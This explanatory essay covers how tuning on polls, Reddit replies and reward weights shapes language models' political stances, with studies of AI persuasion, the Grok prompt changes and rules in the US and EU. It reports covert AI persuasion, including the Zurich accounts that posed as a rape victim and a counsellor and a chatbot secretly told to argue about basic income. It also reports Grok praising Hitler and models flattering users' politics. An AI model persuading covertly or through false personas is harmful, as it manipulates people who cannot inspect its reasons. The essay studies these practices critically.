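These results give no reason to expect models to describe their politics more accurately than their tendency to give in, though they can't rule it out because none of the nine evaluations measures political opinion. Contreras found a similarly weak link between models' descriptions of their everyday habits and what they did. If a chatbot tells a user that it treats both parties fairly, it is roughly describing how AI assistants are supposed to behave, with a slight bias in its own favour.

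## What tuning on survey and Reddit answers does to a model

Poll results and Reddit threads can also serve as training data, for two different purposes. A pollster may want a model to predict how Republicans will answer a question about guns before paying for a survey. A developer may want to change what an assistant says when a user asks about guns. Achieving the first doesn't guarantee the second, because a model can estimate what share of Republicans blame easy access to guns and still give every user the same advice.

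### Learning to predict a group's answers

Suh and colleagues tuned models purely for prediction. Their dataset, SubPOP, takes 3,229 training questions from 53 Pew polls that are not in OpinionQA and records how each of 22 American groups answered them. That gives about 70,000 combinations of group and question. Training on one of them works as follows:

1. The prompt identifies the group through an earlier survey question, such as which part of the country the respondent lives in, with "South" as the answer. It then presents the new question and its options.
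2. The software reads the model's probability for each option letter.
3. It compares these probabilities with the shares of the group that chose each option.
4. It adjusts a small set of added parameters to bring the two closer, leaving the original ones alone.

The comparison in step 3 uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ H(a) log(H(a) / P(a))

H(a) is the share of the group that chose option a, and P(a) is the model's probability for it. If a group splits 60 to 40 and the model gives 90 to 10, the loss is 0.31 with natural logarithms. It falls to zero when the model also gives 60 to 40. The loss grows without limit as the model's probability for an option that some people chose approaches zero, so training discourages the model from giving minority views almost no probability.

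Training a model on the share of a group that chose each answer, instead of only the group's most popular answer, brings it much closer to the group's answers. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on only the most popular answers, its average distance from the groups' answers to OpinionQA was 0.163, little better than the 0.178 from treating every answer as equally likely. Training on the shares reduced the distance to 0.106.

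The table shows their distances as a share of the range between a uniform guess and a resampled group of real people. The General Social Survey is a stricter test than OpinionQA because a different organisation writes and runs it.

| Model | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 49% | 1% | 50% |
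| Llama 2 13B | 5% | 52% | 7% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 56% | 12% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 57% | 27% | 64% |

The gains extended to groups that were not in the training data. SubPOP has no age groups, but for the four age groups in OpinionQA, tuning closed about 45% of the gap between Llama 2 7B's original distance and the best achievable distance. It closed 47% of the gap for the groups in the training data, but less for Orthodox Christians (30%) and people in the "other" racial category (28%).

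A model could predict every group's answers better just by answering more like Americans in general, so Suh and colleagues checked whether the tuned model's predictions depended on the group in the prompt. Real people disagree more the further apart they are in education. Unlike the untuned model, the tuned model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, even though its training data covered only the least educated and college graduates.

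These tests don't show that the model can predict future opinion, because 12 of the 14 OpinionQA polls are older than every poll in the training set. More training data would help, but Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much to bring its distance down from 0.096 to 0.07. At Pew's rate of about 20 polls a year, collecting that much would take more than 60 years, so most of it would have to come from other organisations.

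### Worse results on social media polls

Mao and colleagues tested three of the SubPOP models on MindVote, their set of polls from Reddit and Weibo. All three matched the votes less closely than the general versions of the same models.

| Model | Match, general version | Match, survey-tuned | Most popular option correct, general version | Most popular option correct, survey-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
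| Llama 3 70B | 0.844 | 0.805 | 46.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.807 | 0.774 | 36.9% | 37.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.782 | 36.5% | 37.0% |

The survey-tuned Llama 3 70B covered 38% of the range from an even guess to the ceiling, while the general version covered 53%. Mao and colleagues attribute the lower score to the survey data, which lack the social context of an online discussion. They also found that removing this context from the prompt hurt the survey-tuned models more.

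However, the two versions differ in more than survey data. Suh and colleagues started from base models, while the general versions had already learned to follow instructions. MindVote's prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and then percentages in a structured file, but SubPOP trains only the probabilities of option letters. A tuned base model may therefore do badly because of the format, rather than because it has learned the wrong things about opinion. To separate the two explanations, Mao and colleagues would have needed to test the same base models without survey tuning.

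The starting model matters, though not always in the same direction. Suh and colleagues also tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and its distance on OpinionQA fell from 0.308 to 0.109, close to the tuned base model's 0.106. On the General Social Survey its distance was higher, at 0.148, compared with 0.121 for the tuned base model. Pollsters should therefore test a survey-tuned model on the kind of question they plan to use it for, in the same format, before relying on it.

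### Simulating individual respondents

Predicting what share of a group gives each answer is also easier than simulating its individual members. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested how well existing models simulate individuals. They did not tune the models on survey answers themselves. In their survey, 263 Lithuanian employees responded to 68 statements about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. Each model received 11 facts about each of 100 of these people, such as age, education and position, and answered as that person.

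The simulated employees were too moderate and too consistent. For the typical text-generating model among the 47 tested, answers to a statement varied about half as much as real people's. 3% of its answers were at the ends of the scale, versus 27% of people's. Its answers to different statements had an average correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the 100 real employees.

In an earlier audit, the newest release in eight of ten product lines had a lower overall score than its predecessor, and five of these drops were larger than sampling noise would explain. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that tuning for use as an assistant favours moderate answers, but they did not test this.

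They also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a scale instead of text. As forecasts of a particular person's answers, these probabilities were 6% to 55% worse than the overall answer shares of 163 other employees. This is partly because the profiles contain little useful information. A statistical model fitted to those 163 employees, using the same 11 facts, improved on their overall answer shares by only 1.0%.

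Tuning on data like SubPOP might correct the narrow spread, but it would not teach a model which answers go together in one person, because the tuning treats each question separately. In the audit, drawing every answer independently from the real employees' shares scored 0.99 out of 1 for the match on each statement but 0 for the correlations between statements. A model that predicted every group's shares perfectly would have much the same weakness if a researcher used it to generate individual respondents.

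### Imitating Reddit's Germans, conservatives and teenagers

In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) tried instead to change what a model says when someone asks for its view. They used subreddits such as r/AskAGerman, where anyone may ask a question but only members of the group are supposed to answer. They picked 13 of 91 such forums to represent 11 groups: Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals, conservatives, men, women, teenagers, people over 30 and old people.

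Each training example paired the title of a post with one of its most upvoted direct replies. The researchers removed deleted posts, posts with images or no upvotes, replies that quoted other comments, and anything longer than 75 words. They also removed comments by people who had commented in more than one related forum, such as r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives. They usually kept the top five replies to a post and aimed for 20,000 examples per group, though r/AskAGerman yielded only 11,000.

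They then trained 11 adapters for Llama 2 13B, one for each group. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that software can switch on or off, so a user can ask the same question with different groups' adapters and compare the answers. They had first tried tuning one smaller model with a different prompt for each group, but its answers for different groups overlapped more.

When prompted about stricter gun laws, the conservative adapter generated "No. I believe in more guns", while the liberal adapter's output supported a national register of guns and their owners. The women's adapter generated an answer in the voice of an Australian parent, which Haller and colleagues cite as a sign that their groups overlap. They also acknowledge that they model only the part of each group that posts on Reddit.

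The way Reddit answers are selected narrows the groups further. To be included, a German has to use an English-language site, choose to answer and write a short reply that readers like. Upvotes favour opinions that are popular on the forum, so a conservative who supports background checks may be missing from the training data even if many conservatives agree. Excluding people who comment in both political forums may also remove some of those most willing to talk to the other side.

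Haller and colleagues judged the adapters mainly by reading their replies and did not compare the replies with polls of the groups. Their summary of the answers on guns lists old people as opposing stricter laws, although the full reply for that group begins with "Yes". In an automatic test of tone, 26% of the liberal adapter's texts about liberalism were negative, compared with 21% of its texts about conservatism. Tone is a crude measure of support, but this result is not evidence that the adapter represents liberals accurately.

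### Changing the reward for political arguments

A developer can also change an assistant's politics without human answers for it to imitate. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, a long description of how the model should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 criteria, such as whether a reply overstates its certainty. Liberal and conservative argumentation are separate criteria. A reply's reward is a weighted sum of its scores:

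reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ...

Here, s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. The researchers estimated the initial weights by having each model rank possible replies according to the constitution. They then made the reward more conservative by raising the weight on conservative argument and lowering the weight on liberal argument by the same amount.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are 0.2 for liberal argument, 0.2 for conservative argument and 0.5 for clarity. The researchers then change the liberal weight to 0 and the conservative weight to 0.4.

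| | Liberal argument | Conservative argument | Clarity | Original reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Reply B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

For each question, the researchers tuned the model on the reply with the highest reward. Here, changing one weight replaces reply A with reply B, which is more conservative but also less clear. Such a change can therefore affect other qualities, depending on which replies are available.

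The researchers tried this tuning on three models with 2,000 generated questions about 25 American political topics. Another model judged whether liberals or conservatives would receive each reply more favourably. All three models moved in the intended direction, even on topics left out of the tuning. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B could be tuned to be at least as liberal or as conservative as any existing model in the comparison.

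The measured side effects were fairly small. Changing the political weights had little effect on how harmful the replies were. However, raising the weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, particularly Gemma when its reward strongly favoured conservative arguments. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions were broadly stable across settings, but some tuned models scored below the untuned ones, which suggests that tuning in either political direction sometimes weakened these abilities.

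The political results depend on one model's judgment of what Americans would like, and an average lean doesn't measure the range of arguments. Each side has its own weight, so a developer could raise both to reward replies that develop both sides' arguments. In their political experiment, Gaebler and colleagues moved the weights only in opposite directions.

### Which stage of tuning sets a model's stances

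OpinionGPT and the constitution-based method both tune a model on example replies. Developers usually follow this stage with *preference tuning*, in which the model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how each stage changes a model's stances. They tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, paused at intervals to ask the models 550 questions on 11 topics, and used GPT-4o to classify the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed.

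Training on example replies changed the models quickly. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and replies, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. These shifts match the datasets, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. People mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer can change a model's politics without intending to.

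Preference tuning with two popular datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as "minimal to no", which understates some of their figures, since support for action on climate change rose by 27 points with one method, SimPO. Still, the datasets did little to train the models to change sides, because the better and worse replies usually differed in style rather than stance.

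The researchers then made 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked support for immigration as better, the shift towards support was 0.53 with a method called DPO, 0.15 with SimPO and 0 with PPO. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and reducing the penalty allowed larger shifts. Preference tuning can therefore change a model's stances if the data contain a clear political contrast and the settings allow it.

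Bhatia and colleagues did not study the first phase of training, but *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found signs that political leanings begin there. The researchers sampled the training data of three openly documented models and found 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with those in the models' answers at 0.88, and the pattern was already present in most base models.

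This correlation does not prove that the documents caused the stances. The initial training sets all had similar stances, so the researchers could not see what happens to a model trained on mostly right-leaning text. But the two studies are consistent if early training gives a model most of its leanings and the example replies determine how openly it expresses them. A model tuned on WildChat may look neutral partly because it learned to reply like an older version of ChatGPT.

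Tuning on examples also had the largest effect in an experiment on persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) had 835 people read texts about ten divisive political issues. Tuning on persuasive examples made a model's texts more persuasive, but further preference tuning brought no significant gain. The experiment measured changes in readers' attitudes, so it doesn't show whether the model's own stances changed.

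### Caricature and loss of variety

Tuning, like prompting, can leave a model exaggerating real differences between groups. Suppose that 40% of one group and 60% of another support a policy, and a tuned model predicts 30% and 70%. Each prediction is closer to the right group than to the wrong one, so the model would pass the kind of test that Suh and colleagues ran on education, even though it doubled the gap from 20 points to 40. To detect this, a tester has to compare the predicted gap with the real gap on each question. Suh and colleagues compared the model's predictions with people's answers instead, so their test does not rule out exaggeration.

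How varied a tuned model's answers are depends heavily on what the developer treats as the right answer. SubPOP rewards a model for reproducing the disagreements within a group. OpinionGPT trains on a few popular replies, and the constitution-based method keeps only one reply per question. These last two methods could make answers more alike even when the average lean is what the developer wanted, but neither study measured how much the variety changed.

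None of these studies tuned a model on survey shares and then gave it ordinary requests for advice, so it is unknown whether learning to predict Republicans' answers would change what the model tells a user who hasn't mentioned Republicans. The studies also didn't measure coverage before and after tuning. A developer could test both by tuning copies of one model on SubPOP, on Reddit replies and on unrelated text of the same length, then giving all the copies the same poll questions and requests for advice. The copy tuned on unrelated text would show how much of any change comes from tuning in general.

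## Ethical limits on tuning models to shape opinions

A developer who can measure how far a model's answers are from the public's can also tune the model to reduce that distance. When Santurkar and colleagues released the OpinionQA dataset, they described it as a probe to help developers understand a model and help users report groups it represents badly, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized".

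One of their reasons is that a higher score isn't always better, since matching the public perfectly would mean matching its prejudices too. Making a model easier to steer could help people who want a personal assistant, but it could also deepen polarisation and create echo chambers. They also left open whether a match on multiple-choice questions would carry over to conversation, and later studies have found that it often doesn't.

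A score also stops being good evidence once a developer trains on it. Suppose a developer tunes a model on OpinionQA's 1,498 questions until its alignment score rises from 0.70 to 0.95. The model may have learned which answer letters to favour on those questions and still give everyone who asks about guns the same one-sided advice, in which case the higher score would be a poor guide to how it behaves in conversation.

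How much any of this matters depends on whether a model's leaning changes what its users think.

### How far chatbots move people's views

Even a writing aid can shift people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one side, which shifted both what they wrote and their answers in a later survey. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, and his team later ran two experiments with more than 2,500 people on issues such as the death penalty and votes for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, biased suggestions moved people almost half a point on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of them. About three-quarters of those who received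 suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer about possible mistakes did little to reduce the effect.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them which it was. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Participants who noticed the bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't. The other task used obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, on which few people have firm views.

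In the largest experiments, researchers instruct the model to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models told only to be persuasive shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to supply facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

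In the same study, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies from a chatbot would persuade the listener most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a developer who tunes a model to persuade people may unintentionally make it produce more false statements.

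Newer models persuade people better than experts do, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had since been coached. The advantage seems to come from the amount of information a model can supply rather than from special insight into people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well as attitudes.

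Models shift people's opinions less when they already have a strong view. Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to Scientific American, opinions shifted by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, and the shifts were larger in Canada and Poland. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

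All of these experiments begin by getting people to write or talk about the chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without this step in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

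| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words on the subject per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

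Four in ten people in the stealth-instruction group never saw basic income mentioned, although the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the site to encourage the topic. Among people whose chatbot did make its argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument saw it more than twice as often as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. A passing mention of basic income may be much less persuasive than a sustained conversation about it.

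The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the stealth arguments were weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the British study, about 0.14 would remain after a month, still four times the stealth effect. The 95% interval for the stealth effect just reaches zero. A one-point shift among a million voters would be 10,000 votes, but the interval for that estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

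Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. This is a fair challenge to the more dramatic predictions, but an effect of 0.034 was barely detectable in a randomised experiment with more than 2,500 people in the final comparison, so nobody would notice an effect that size in ordinary life.

The stealth result is reassuring about developers' choices on issues that users seldom mention, but less so on issues that users raise themselves. Velez and colleagues tested an instruction that allowed at most one mention per conversation, whereas a tuned leaning can affect every answer on a subject. It has many opportunities to do so in advice on personal dilemmas, where models promote their own side most strongly.

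### Grok and its owner's complaints

The best-documented case of a company adjusting a chatbot's politics is that of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The New York Times gave Grok 41 political questions written by NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and repeated them using xAI's system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results. With the May 2025 prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and he promised a fix. With the 6 July prompt, Grok answered the same question by saying that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

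The instructions behind such changes were short. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes one telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another told it not to avoid politically incorrect views if it could substantiate them.

By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The difference between subject areas had grown, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. xAI's control was crude in other ways too. In early July, after the instruction about political incorrectness, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI temporarily withdrew the prompt.

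The Times counted the answers that moved, but its count doesn't show how far they moved or whether they changed any reader's opinion. The results are still good evidence of where the slant came from, because a version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. So xAI produced most of the slant through prompts rather than tuning, but the ethical question is the same for users, who see only the answer.

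A conservative chatbot is no more objectionable in itself than a conservative newspaper, but xAI deserves criticism for promising "political neutrality" while changing answers that its owner disliked. A company that quietly moved its chatbot to the left would deserve the same criticism.

### The undisclosed experiment on r/changemyview

On the subreddit r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts to measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reports that neither the members nor the moderators knew. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed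 as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules and that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. iAfrica reports that the university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to inform participants as much as possible. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*.

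Critics objected to the lack of consent and the deception, not to research on persuasion as such. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* notes that OpenAI had run a similar study with material from the same subreddit, but had recruited testers to evaluate the posts. The basic income experiment has since made one possible reply from the Zurich team much weaker, namely that a paid tester rating an argument isn't a person changing their mind. Voters in that experiment knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive content, and the researchers could still measure covert persuasion over eight weeks of fairly ordinary use.

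The personas also did a different kind of harm from a strong argument. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. When a comment begins "as a trauma counsellor", the writer's experience is part of the reason for believing it. Readers can't inspect that reason if they have no way of knowing that the counsellor doesn't exist.

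The distinction suggests a test for tuning, which is whether the developer could tell users its purpose without defeating it. Honest persuasion can survive such disclosure. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling participants that the model was biased against their party weakened its correction by 28%. Since most of the effect remained, the result also suggests that a notice about bias doesn't fully protect people from a misleading model.

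### Who should choose a model's leaning?

Limits on tuning models toward chosen opinions are appealing because a handful of companies serve more people than any newspaper does, and their users can't see the tuning. A complete ban would be the simplest limit, but developers couldn't follow it literally, because ordinary collections of example replies already change a model's stances. Few people would want a developer to leave a model undecided about domestic violence, either. A developer can instead refuse to tune with the aim of changing users' opinions on questions where informed people disagree, and can measure and report the leanings that appear unintentionally. The developer would still have to decide which questions those are and defend the list.

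Tuning a model only toward balance avoids favouring one side, but balanced text can still shift opinions in one direction. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing. The chatbot may have misled them, or they may have known little about the topic and the facts favoured the liberal position, but we can't tell which from a transcript.

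*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a way to investigate whether a chatbot informs people or biases them. It takes proposals from deliberative polls, in which citizens give their opinions before and after discussing an issue, and has other people discuss the same proposals with a chatbot. If the chatbot moves opinions in the same direction as the deliberation did, its influence looks more like information than like bias. This is a better standard than requiring that nobody's opinion change, since learning something often changes an opinion. However, it depends on how well the original polls' organisers informed their participants, and it can't be applied to proposals that no such poll has covered.

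Others would let the public decide through a fair procedure. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tried this on a small scale. Groups of four or five people in Britain each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A tuned model turned the opinions into 16 candidate statements, and a second model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each candidate. The researchers then combined the predictions into a score for the whole group:

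W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement, n is the number of people and α sets how much the least satisfied people count. When α is 0, W is the plain average. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest predicted agreement in the group. In an invented example, four people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7 and 2 and another 5, 5, 5 and 5. The first statement has the higher average, 5.75 to 5, but the second has the higher minimum, 5 to 2. Choosing α is therefore a political decision, although in this experiment the choice made no reliable difference to people's ratings.

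For 40.8% of the questions that initially divided a group, the method produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members' agreement with the resulting statement was 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, so the statements did reflect what people had written.

A consensus statement can leave out a minority's view, as one of the published examples shows. Two participants thought speed limits were mostly fine, and a third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The model began its statement with the view that current limits were appropriate, and it turned the third person's case into a call for better education about fast driving. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous and so misrepresent the minority.

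Who takes part also matters, and a good average rating can hide an unfair procedure. Kirk and colleagues used the ratings in PRISM, their collection of 8,011 conversations with 21 models, to simulate letting different samples of Americans choose a model. They calculated how well each sample's favourite suited everyone else. Small samples were more likely to pick a model that people in general liked less, and a sample of only men tended to pick one that suited other people worse. With samples of 100 white people, the average rating across the population went up, but people who weren't white were worse off than under a representative sample.

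Even a perfectly representative procedure would pass on the majority's prejudices. Supporters can answer that democracies protect some rights from majority vote, and that a developer can likewise set and publish a few limits in advance. The problem of scale is harder to answer, because five people's agreement on a statement about speed limits gives it no authority over millions who didn't take part.

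Letting users choose would respect their differences. The model that the most Americans preferred in PRISM won only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, so no single model will please everyone. But choice could also create the echo chamber that Santurkar and colleagues feared. Some models already adapt to users' politics without being asked. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested six systems with scripted users who differed only in their stated politics. GPT accommodated users consistently, while Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused most users but engaged more with conservatives, without accommodating them.

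A setting that the user picks is easier to defend than one the model infers, because the user knows about it and can change it. A developer can also limit what the setting controls. For example, users might choose which values the model prioritizes in its advice, while the model still gives everyone the same facts and mentions the main opposing arguments. That would reduce the risk of an echo chamber, though people who dislike the opposing arguments could still switch to a chatbot that omits them.

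Finally, no tuning is neutral and somebody has to choose, so some would leave the decision to developers. That doesn't make every choice equally acceptable or excuse developers from explaining theirs. There is only weak evidence that dissatisfied users will leave, as defenders of this view can argue. In the basic income experiment, people with the stealth chatbot were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Users also can't leave because of a bias they haven't noticed, and most people who received biased writing suggestions thought the suggestions were balanced.

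The most defensible arrangement combines parts of these positions. A developer would not secretly tune a model to change users' opinions on contested questions. It would aim by default for accurate answers that cover the main views, and let users adjust the rest. A representative group can advise on any remaining choices, provided that the developer also publishes the minority's view.

### What US and EU rules require

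The main federal rule in the United States is Executive Order 14319, which President Trump issued in July 2025. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

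The exception makes disclosure important. The order directs officials to let vendors comply by disclosing information such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and to avoid demanding a model's parameters where practicable. Federal contracts must include the principles, and a vendor that breaks them may have to pay for its model's removal. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma but sets no numerical test of neutrality, so an agency still has to choose a standard. Companies can still offer the public a chatbot with any political leaning, so the changes to Grok's public version did not breach the order.

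The EU's AI Act applies to private products too, but its ban on manipulation is narrow. Article 5, in force since February 2025, prohibits an AI system only if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
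- As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A hidden instruction to argue for or against basic income might count as deceptive, but a shift of 0.034 standard deviations in an attitude is unlikely to meet the other conditions. The article is about harmful decisions, while most of the experiments measured opinions.

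The Act separately classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. Such systems face duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. A general chatbot that leans one way would not obviously fall into this class, because influencing votes is not its intended use. Article 50 also requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure does not cover a chatbot's politics, and neither the order nor these articles require a company to tell the public which way its tuning has moved a chatbot's answers.

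### Questions to settle before tuning

Much of the responsibility therefore stays with the people who tune the models. Before using survey answers or Reddit posts to do so, they should be able to answer these questions in writing.

1. What is the tuning for? A model built to predict poll answers should not go into a public assistant without a new review.
2. Who has agreed to it? Survey respondents agreed to answer questions, and Reddit users wrote for other readers, whatever the site's terms allow. People who take part in a test of persuasion should at least know that they are in a study and may meet attempts to change their minds, and should learn the details afterwards.
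3. What will users learn about it? A useful notice names the contested topics that the tuning affected, the direction of any intended change and the date. It should cover the system prompt as well, since xAI needed only a few sentences to move Grok.
4. Whose views count, and who chose them? The answer should include the groups that the data leave out, the weight given to minorities and any opinions that the developer excluded in advance.
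5. Which checks will the developer keep out of training? These should include poll questions from another organisation and ordinary requests for advice, along with tests of factual accuracy, because training for persuasion can reduce it. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders send a chatbot the same prompts repeatedly to detect political changes. The developer should decide before seeing the results how large a shift would stop the release.
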